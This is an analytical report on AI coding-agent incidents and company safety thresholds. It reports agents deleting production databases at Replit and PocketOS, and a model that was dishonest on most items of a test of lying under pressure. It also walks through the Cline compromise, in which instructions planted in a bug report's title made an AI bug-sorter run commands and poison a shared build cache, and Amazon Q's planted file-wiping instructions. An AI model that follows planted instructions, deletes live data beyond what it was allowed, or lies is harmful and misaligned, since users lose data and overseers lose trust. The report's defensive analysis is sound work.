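*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The risk also depends on how many times agents worked with similar access and nothing went wrong, a number nobody has published. The accident rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million such runs, or about one in 5.3 million if there were a billion.

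Agents do a great deal of uneventful work. Pang and colleagues cite a dataset with hundreds of thousands of pull requests that agents wrote in public repositories. Most of those agents probably couldn't touch a production database, so pull requests are the wrong denominator for an incident rate. A useful denominator would be the number of sessions in which the agent could have changed live data, and only the companies running agents, or their vendors, have the logs to count those.

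The count of incidents is also unreliable. The public knows about the Replit and PocketOS incidents because two founders with large audiences posted about them, and about the Kiro incident because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Records can also exaggerate the harm. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

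Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real Claude Code sessions comes closer to measuring how often serious harm occurs. Its threshold for serious harm is deleting rows from a production database or something comparable, according to @IT. But Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

Engineers also delete databases, and these incidents can't show whether agents are more dangerous than the engineers they replace without a count of how many tasks each performs. They also can't show how well approvals work, because a person's refusal of a dangerous command is rarely reported. The finding that all three agents had production access is of limited use, because only agents with that access can damage production and appear in a collection of such accidents. Measuring how much a missing approval or a shared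 database adds to the risk would require checking how common each is among agents that never caused trouble.

A single incident can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. Before 24 April, Crane believed that his domain token couldn't delete a database and that an agent working on staging couldn't reach production, but one request proved him wrong about both.

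## The Cline compromise: an AI agent inside a build pipeline

Cline makes an open-source coding agent that developers run in a code editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. That person probably gained the ability to publish it through a second agent, which Cline's maintainers used to sort incoming bug reports. This second agent had no access to production, whereas the agents that deleted live data at Replit and PocketOS had that access and were working for their own users.

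### A bug sorter that could run commands

The maintainers set up this second agent on 21 December 2025, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026). Whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, a workflow ran Anthropic's Claude to analyse it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the machine that ran the workflow.

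The job's permissions looked modest because it could read the repository and write to the issue tracker but couldn't change the code. Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), the security researcher who reported the weakness, writes in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed to the job was the key to Cline's Anthropic account.

The danger came from the cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps between jobs so that a build doesn't have to download everything again. The bug-sorting job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly version, an early release for testers. Someone who could run commands in the bug-sorting job could therefore replace files that the publishing job would later load and run.

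| | Bug-sorting job | Nightly release job | Production release job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what started it | Anyone who opened an issue | A daily schedule | Needed a maintainer's approval |
| Shared cache | Could write to it | Loaded files from it | Didn't load files from it |
| Publishing credentials | None | Yes | Yes |

The nightly job's credentials were as powerful as the production ones. The two registries that carry Cline's editor extension tie a publishing token to the publisher, and Cline published the nightly and production versions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to a single package, but Cline used the same package for both. An attacker with the nightly token could publish a production release without running the production job, and so without the maintainer's approval.

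### Prompt injection

An attacker could reach the first job by writing instructions into the title of an issue. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. Simon Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website mistakes a visitor's text for a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a model receives its developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

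Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. Developers who confuse the two may ignore prompt injection because they think the risk is that a chatbot will embarrass the company that trained it, which doesn't bother them much.

In Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instructions every time. In the Trajectory Labs tests, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, even without a reviewer. But an attacker can keep trying through a public issue tracker. At a 0.09% success rate, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and somebody might notice a thousand suspicious bug reports, but a low success rate is less reassuring when attackers choose how many times to try. Willison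 says that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade".

### The lethal trifecta, spread across two jobs

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three together.

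Cline's bug sorter read strangers' text and could reach the internet. It had direct access to little private data beyond the Anthropic key, since Cline's code is public. Somebody who applied Willison's test to this job alone would have found all three elements, but might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a stolen key and a large bill. The publishing credentials were in the nightly job, which didn't read issues but was connected to the bug sorter through the cache.

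The trifecta is mainly a test for data theft. It doesn't cover whether an agent can alter something that another program relies on, which matters at least as much in a build pipeline.

### A release that nobody merged

Code review covers the code in the repository, but a release also contains whatever the build adds, such as packages that it downloads or restores from a cache. An attacker who controls the build can change the release without touching the repository. They can also copy the publishing key and publish a release without going through the build.

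Someone published the unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, by using the npm token directly. Rizwan reports that every commit on Cline's main branch during the period came from an authorised team member or a contributor whose work had passed review, so a rule requiring two approvals for each merge would have made no difference. Requiring someone to click a button before a workflow starts, as GitHub does for Copilot's pushes, would not have helped either, because the bug sorter never pushed anything.

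Slow responses also contributed to the compromise. Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, followed up by email and direct message, and published his findings on 9 February after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. It checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. The next day somebody emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials. He passed the message on, and Cline told him on 11 February that it had revoked everything, but the exposed token still worked six days later.

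How the attacker got the token is less certain. Khan found odd failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the cache. He considers the bug sorter the most obvious route but doesn't claim to know. A security newsletter, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, states as fact that the attacker found Khan's public test before he announced it and then used the bug sorter. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that this "reportedly" happened. Cline accepts that the route through the bug sorter was open, whether or not this attacker used it.

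### Eight hours and about 4,000 downloads

The bad version was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected is unknown, because one developer or one automated build can download a package many times. The attack did not affect the editor extensions, through which Khan thought an attacker could have reached millions of developers.

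Installing version 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, without the user's permission. The rest of the program was identical to the previous release. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate software that "does not pose a security risk". Likhith, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, calls it a persistent foothold because it keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer. He also mentions a serious flaw in older versions, though the package fetched the latest one, which presumably had the fix. Rizwan's description seems too generous, because an agent with access to a developer's files and passwords is a risk if the developer doesn't know it is there, even though nobody has reported any harm. The attacker could also have used the same token to publish something far worse.

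Cline replaced version 2.3.0 with a clean version and revoked the right token. It removed the bug sorter, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working. When Rizwan wrote, the company was still setting up a formal process for handling security reports.

### Amazon's Q extension

Seven months earlier, a hacker had tampered with Amazon's coding assistant, Q, by a different route. In July 2025 Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the Q extension for the VS Code editor with the hacker's instructions inside it. The instructions were for an AI agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater".

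The attack began with a pull request, which an automatic build ran before anyone had accepted the code. An AWS bulletin on the build service (2025) explains that code in such a build could extract the token that the service used to access the repository. In this case the token could also write to the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the intruder committed the malicious code and Amazon's release process then included it automatically. AWS revoked the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

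A mistake in the intruder's code prevented any damage. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running, while the security company Wiz says in *CodeBreach* that it ran on users' machines before failing.

The attacker at Cline probably got in through an AI agent, whereas the attacker at Amazon got in through an ordinary build and hoped to use an AI agent to do the damage. A person reading every commit before the release could have found the malicious code in Amazon's repository, but there was no such commit at Cline.

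### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest fix at Cline would have been to remove the agent's shell access. An agent can sort bug reports by reading them and adding labels, and Khan recommended limiting its tools to roughly those tasks. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only. An agent that fixes bugs is harder to restrict because it has to run code to test its work.

Separate credentials limit the damage if one is stolen. Khan suggested publishing nightly versions as a separate package under a separate account, so that someone who stole the nightly token could reach only testers. Maintainers would have to manage a second account, and testers would have to switch packages.

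Cline now also publishes to npm only with temporary credentials that GitHub issues to a particular job. Likhith says Cline's earlier releases already used this method. If so, the exposed token was a leftover that bypassed it, and Cline could have deleted the token with almost no downside.

Temporary credentials don't protect a release job that an attacker has already entered. On 11 May 2026 attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, another open-source project. InfoQ (2026) reports that they used a poisoned cache to get into the release pipeline and obtained temporary credentials there, without stealing npm credentials beforehand. According to the advisory text reproduced by Rapid7, the packages went out under TanStack's genuine publishing identity, so a check of the publisher would have found nothing wrong.

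Another remedy is to keep secrets out of any job that reads public input. GitHub does this in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in build pipelines. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent works in a container without access to credentials, and other components connect to the model and to outside tools on its behalf. The system holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then filters them and can cap their number, for example at three pull requests per run. GitHub acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the machine they run on.

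Cline's bug sorter came close to satisfying the no-secrets rule, but it was still dangerous because it could write to the shared cache. GitHub has since closed much of this gap. Its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), announced in June, lets jobs that outsiders can start read the main branch's cache but not write to it. By that description, the change would have covered Cline's bug sorter. A few projects lose some caching unless they add a separate job to save the files. Khan's stricter advice, which Cline followed, is to use no cache in release jobs. This adds a few minutes to each build, which seems worthwhile for a job that holds the credentials to publish updates to every user.

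Limiting a coding agent's network access makes it harder for an attacker to send stolen data out or control the machine remotely. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this restriction as mandatory. Approving each connection by hand would bring back approval fatigue, so the guide recommends a short list of permitted destinations. For most coding agents, that list would probably include GitHub and npm, where anyone can publish code.

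A firewall also can't stop an agent from leaking data through a channel it is supposed to use. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, by the software vendor Aident, describes an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The researchers used a public issue to steer one of GitHub's Agentic Workflows that could read private repositories and post public comments. The workflow had all three parts of Willison's trifecta, and its public comments provided a channel for leaking data. Narrower read access would have helped more than another network rule, though an agent that can read only one repository is less useful to a company whose code is spread across many.

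### "Trigger builds" is too narrow

Cline's bug sorter would have met little of Factory's 2025 definition. It could read the repository, which might count as access to a production codebase, but it couldn't push commits, didn't trigger the release build and didn't hold the publishing credentials. It also wouldn't have been frontier-level, because sorting bug reports with a commercially available model was hardly a significant advance.

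Factory was still right to include builds and internal secrets among the powers that call for extra care, and this case supports those two items more than the one about pushing commits. But the wording misses agents that can influence a build that something else triggers, or reach secrets through a job they never control directly. A better condition would cover any agent that can change what a release job loads or runs. A company can check for such agents by listing the code, packages, cached files and settings that its release job uses, then finding out who and what can write to each.

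This can fairly be called a rule for build pipelines in general, since the Amazon attacker got in without an agent's help. At Cline, the agent let more people use techniques that Khan says were already well known individually. Rizwan compares giving a model a shell while it reads public input to giving every GitHub user a shell. Previously, an outsider usually had to submit code that the pipeline would run or take over a maintainer's account, but at Cline an outsider only had to write the title of a bug report.

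A company could apply the condition to every program in the pipeline and treat an agent that reads public text as if the public could give it commands. The model's ability would matter little, as with the Replit deletion, because Claude Opus 4.5 needed no unusual skill to run the command it was given.

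## Magic's policy: a benchmark score as the trigger

Cline's bug sorter was dangerous because of what it could access. But in the safety policy of Magic, a company that trains its own coding models, extra safeguards depend on how well a model writes code, regardless of what it can access.

Magic's business explains much of this choice. Sequoia Capital, a Magic investor, says on its podcast page *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI* that Steinberger started the company in 2022 to automate the software engineering needed to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He thinks Magic must train its own large models to do this. Unlike Factory, Magic can therefore test a model at the end of training, before there is a product or a customer.

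### What happens at 50%

Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024. Its trigger, which METR quotes in the December 2025 edition of its survey, is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. When a Magic model exceeds that score at the end of a training run, Magic must add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" to the policy before "substantial further model development" and before releasing the model to the public. If adequate tests aren't ready by then, Magic promises to halt further model development until they are.

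If a model scores 51%, Magic therefore has to finish the tests that could show whether the model is dangerous, but the score itself doesn't mean that Magic considers it dangerous. Magic also promises to develop these tests, with advice from experts, before it deploys frontier coding models. The tests are meant to cover four threat models, which are ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

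| Threat model | Magic's example of a capability that would need strong mitigations |
|---|---|
| Cyberoffense | An expert attacker can find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure at a tenth of the cost, or a talented undergraduate-level attacker has a substantial chance of breaking it with three months and $1 million of computing |
| AI research | The model dramatically speeds up AI progress or can replace high-level machine learning researchers |
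| Autonomous replication | Given its own weights and told to do so, the model could support itself through cybercrime and make any number of copies of itself |
| Biological weapons assistance | A non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help, or an expert could make a new biological threat |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)

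If the risk from any of the four passes what Magic calls a "red-line", the company will adopt safety measures. In the worst case, these include delaying or pausing development until Magic has dealt with the danger. Factory's policy has no condition for halting development.

Apart from the score, though, the policy is mostly imprecise. Magic's engineers would know that a model had scored 53%, but could still disagree about whether another month of training was "substantial" or a set of tests "adequate". Magic describes the capability levels in the table as "high-level, illustrative", so they aren't exact thresholds either.

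Magic also has a relative trigger. Before publicly deploying a model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance", it will evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities and make sure it has sufficient protections. This resembles Factory's "significantly advances current capabilities", but Factory does not specify a baseline, while Magic presumably means the industry's frontier.

### What LiveCodeBench measures

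LiveCodeBench consists of problems from the programming contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem describes a task in words, and the model writes a program to solve it. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes a setup in which the benchmark runs the program on hidden test cases, with a limit of six seconds for each. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems the model solves with one submitted answer.

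If the double-charge bug were a contest problem, the task might be to count the purchases in a list of payments, where two payments with the same request number are one purchase. A model that can write a short loop would get this right, because the problem states what counts as a repeat. The agent in the payments service had to work that out for itself, and it went wrong by treating payments with the same customer and amount as repeats.

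The contest version also has no shared repository, build pipeline or live database, so a model can't lose points by deploying too early or gain any by stopping to ask. Its score doesn't change with its access, so the PocketOS agent's model would have scored the same on LiveCodeBench if Crane had never left the token in a file.

Even as a test of programming, LiveCodeBench covers only part of what a coding agent does. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that its MAI-Thinking-1 model scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 but 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, where models must change real codebases. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, but this model would pass a 50% threshold easily on LiveCodeBench and only just on SWE-Bench Pro, so the choice of benchmark can matter as much as the threshold.

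Magic's policy is about catastrophes, and its four threat models don't include deleting a customer database. LiveCodeBench is an easy-to-run proxy for those threats. Skill at contest problems is probably somewhat related to cyberoffense and AI research, and much less to making a pandemic agent. Magic may have reasoned that a coding model that fails half of the benchmark's problems is unlikely to be dangerous in any of the four ways. That seems plausible for the kind of model Magic trains, but the score isn't enough to confirm it.

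### From 50% to 87.7%

Microsoft's result came roughly two years after Magic published its policy. A model exactly at Magic's threshold fails half the problems, while MAI-Thinking-1 fails about one in eight. Microsoft describes the model only as among the strongest of similar size, so 87.7% may not have been the best score at the time.

The date when models first passed 50% depends on the version of the test, and Magic doesn't specify a version in its trigger sentence. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports results on problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Version 6, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses it, has 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. A model could score above 50% on one of these sets and below 50% on the other.

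The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports the average of eight runs, with a limit of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. In another setting, the model can run Python code up to 100 times before it answers. A developer who set a lower token limit would probably get a lower score from the same model. Magic is not among the seven companies that METR credits with committing to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

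A model's score also depends partly on chance. If a model can solve half of all problems of this kind, its score on a random set of 454 will usually fall between about 45% and 55%. Magic could treat a score of 49% as a pass or as a near miss, and a careful company would treat it as a near miss and look again. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Magic's trigger sentence gives only the 50% figure, though 50% was arguably itself a margin, since Magic set it as an early warning well short of the dangers in its table.

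LiveCodeBench's designers record the date of each contest so that testers can choose problems published after a model's training data ends. But *MAS-OPD*, a paper from September 2026, still tests models on version 6, which may contain nothing newer than spring 2025. A model trained in 2026 could have learned the solutions to some of those problems, so part of its score might come from memory.

### What an old threshold still does

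Magic's threshold is a fixed score, so more models meet it over time, whereas under Factory's relative test an agent can drop out of the frontier-level class as its abilities become ordinary. Magic's approach errs on the safer side, because the result is unnecessary testing.

The 50% trigger only requires Magic to add its tests and planned mitigations to the policy. After that, passing 50% again has no further effect, and protection depends on the red lines and the quality of the tests. If every new model scores far above 50%, the score also can't show which ones need a closer look.

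Magic expected to revise the threshold. The policy allows the company to raise it if public evidence emerges that models above it can "freely proliferate" without a significant risk of catastrophe, and also to change the benchmarks. Magic's board must approve any change, with input from outside security and AI safety advisers. This procedure is sensible, although Magic could be tempted to use it just when the threshold becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their policies, and that outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from a justified update when the company doesn't publish its reasons.

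Raising the threshold would help only for a while. At 90%, it would be just above Microsoft's June score, leaving only ten points to distinguish better models. LiveCodeBench also excludes problems above a certain difficulty, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model does on harder ones. Magic could switch to LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses harder problems, mainly from top contests, but it would have to work out again what score should cause concern.

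G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, avoids part of this problem by comparing its model with other companies' models. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than a model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. As evaluators clear stronger models, G42 can use those for the comparison. The method doesn't work when no cleared model is as strong as the new one, but G42 would want a full evaluation in that case anyway.

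### The case for a number

METR notes that Magic and xAI rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most other companies with such policies. Magic's number has an advantage over Factory's adjectives because anyone with access to a model can check whether it exceeds 50% by running the public LiveCodeBench problems. Before release, only Magic and those it invites have that access. Magic's engineering team runs the tests, possibly with outside advisers, and has to tell the leadership and the board immediately if a model passes the threshold. The policy also refers to private coding benchmarks, which outsiders can't check in the same way.

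A numerical threshold is also harder to reinterpret under commercial pressure. Factory's staff could persuade themselves before a release deadline that a new version of Droid isn't a "significant" advance, but a score of 55% would clearly exceed Magic's 50% threshold.

A company might still decide that a clear limit doesn't apply to a particular model. To be released under xAI's policy, a model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing a version of the policy with this limit. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model works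 as an agent. That seems right, since a coding agent that lies about its tests can do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation. Magic's trigger leaves less room for xAI's argument because it covers Magic's models in general, and the company builds them for coding.

The best argument for Magic's design is that the trigger applies before anyone grants access. Droid's permission levels and GitHub's branch rules protect a customer only while the agent runs under them. Someone who stole Magic's weights could connect the model to any tools and credentials available. Magic therefore plans much stronger protection for its weights once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the four areas. A rule based on pushes and production access would not call for that protection if the model had never been connected to a repository.

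A quick first test also suits a small developer. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pandemic agent takes specialists and a lot of time, which would be wasted on a model that can barely program. METR describes Magic's approach as one for companies that haven't yet trained and deployed frontier models, where intensive testing starts only as their models approach frontier performance.

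A benchmark score measures a model's ability. Someone still has to decide how much danger comes with that ability, and the score doesn't show how much risk Magic will accept. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, including Magic, and all of them scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm that a company is prepared to allow.

### Has any Magic model passed 50%?

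The policy seems to have changed little, if at all, since 2024. METR quotes the same threat models in its March 2025 and December 2025 editions, and the December edition still gives the 50% trigger. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published policies, has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not for Magic.

Magic's policy calls for quarterly reports to the board on its models' benchmark scores and on progress in carrying out the policy. These reports are internal, so the public can't use them to check whether any model has passed the threshold. In the December 2025 excerpts, Magic still promises to develop the dangerous-capability tests and to publish a full set of mitigations later. If the excerpts reflect Magic's position at the time, it may be that none of its models had yet scored above 50%. Or one may have done so, and Magic paused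 further development and release while it wrote the tests. Magic may also have passed the threshold and not done what it had promised.

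## Thresholds for automated AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Magic's 50% trigger works as an early warning for a company whose models might not yet program well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have long had models that program well, and their policies set much higher thresholds. They call for stronger safeguards once models can do the work of AI researchers or dramatically speed up that work.

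Much of AI research is software engineering. A coding agent can write training code, start an experiment, read the results and try again. If this speeds up development of the next model, that model may speed up the one after it. Anthropic worries that every other danger from AI would then arrive sooner too, perhaps before safeguards were ready. Six of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 cover automated AI research in some form.

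### Twice as fast or five times as fast

METR's comparison quotes an Anthropic policy that the company has since rewritten. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's thresholds come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach in May, but in August, after an incident involving its own agents, the company said it would rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind's thresholds come from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

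| Developer | Threshold for speed | Threshold for replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress runs at twice the baseline rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | An agent is a superhuman research scientist |
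| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | A model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |

A model reaches the threshold in each row if it meets either condition. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for a model that helps each of its researchers about as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, measured against what those researchers had in 2024.

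Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", and "any team" could mean every team or at least one. Anthropic and OpenAI give numbers, so their speed thresholds look more exact than Factory's "significantly advances". But nobody can use a public test to check whether a model meets them, as anyone with access to the model can for Magic's threshold.

### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

Anthropic measures how fast AI capabilities improve, and a doubling of that pace means two years' progress in one. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. A company moving at double the normal rate would therefore increase its effective scale 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold (9 × 2).

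Doubling the researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them even if an agent writes the code in an hour.

Anthropic compares the pace of AI progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, if the expected rate were 10 points a year on some index of AI ability and the fastest rate were 12, the index would have to rise by 24 points a year to be at least double both.

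The threshold wouldn't be met if Anthropic doubled the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. But it only has to be *plausible* that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic can't dismiss a doubling because the cause is unproven. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

None of this directly addresses what a particular coding agent can do. Anthropic's earlier policy came closer, with a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross it. But Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

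Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the entry-level threshold with a test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It was unclear to readers whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and a revision in April specified that it meant doubling progress.

Critics could accuse Anthropic of removing a threshold just as its models reached it. Anthropic could reply that a threshold nobody can measure isn't much use, and that it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. Both arguments seem partly right. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, may be sensible, but version 3.4 still doesn't include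 one.

### The tests ran out

The developers began with tests of research engineering. In 2025 OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, reported scores on machine-learning competitions and on real pull requests by its own staff. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks designed by METR. These tests are much closer to measuring the ability to automate AI research than LiveCodeBench's contest problems are, but they too stop being useful once models can complete nearly all the tasks.

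By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report of the same name. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that the threshold had not been met, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

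Once the tests were exhausted, the argument relied on estimates of how fast the company as a whole was progressing. METR had already been sceptical of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published an external review in May, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and even the updated version concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

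The August figures were very close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. The public wording was accurate but did not show how close the figure was to 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Estimates of this kind are surely too imprecise for a gap of 0.03 to settle the matter.

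### Met in November, on the strength of future models

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. On 9 November, its card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said this model didn't meet the threshold either, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that the threshold had been met.

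The statement was in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to Zinner, the company based its determination on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and not on observations of its current ones. The policy allows this because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. A card for one model can also be consistent with a forecast for the whole company.

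Companies have good reason to act on a forecast, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. A company that waits for proof will put its safeguards in place late. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Outsiders can't check the determination because very little of the evidence for it is public. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from communicating forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern given that the threshold is about automated AI research.

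Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In November Anthropic decided that the threshold had been met, but it didn't name any model that had crossed it. Read literally, the policy might not yet require a review, though Anthropic has had METR review its reports anyway. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

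### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

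The intern sounds like the assistant in OpenAI's High level, since both help a human researcher. It is well short of Critical, which requires either a superhuman scientist or a fivefold speed-up. But OpenAI set "intern" as a research goal, and reaching it doesn't determine the safety level. A system could finish many assigned tasks and hardly change the pace of research if those tasks weren't the bottleneck.

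*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, almost three years' worth of progress would happen in seven months, before the condition was satisfied. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

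The timing objection seems right about the speed condition. OpenAI could in principle declare a model Critical earlier if it found that the model was a superhuman scientist, but that is no easier to measure. The essay proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. This would be a clearer rule than OpenAI's, but METR said in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so somebody would first have to build a test with much longer tasks.

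### Who decides, and what happens next

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a risk report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers being just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve it. The trust can request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

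OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that approves the threat models and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision. At Google DeepMind, internal governance councils decide. Factory says less about its Safety Review. At each company, the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed work for the company, which would have to slow down if it had been.

METR quotes OpenAI as requiring safeguards before release and suitable security during development for a model at the High threshold. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a model at that level of self-improvement. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For its research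 thresholds, this requirement covers large-scale use inside the company as well as public releases.

Anthropic's plans for its own threshold include:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development work, which AI then searches for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including attempts to fool the tests themselves
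- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than its outside bug hunters do

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the last of these as complete on 6 October 2026, a month before the determination. Anthropic had tested the classifiers that guard its models from biological weapons requests, comparing an automated attacker with bug bounties run between April and September.

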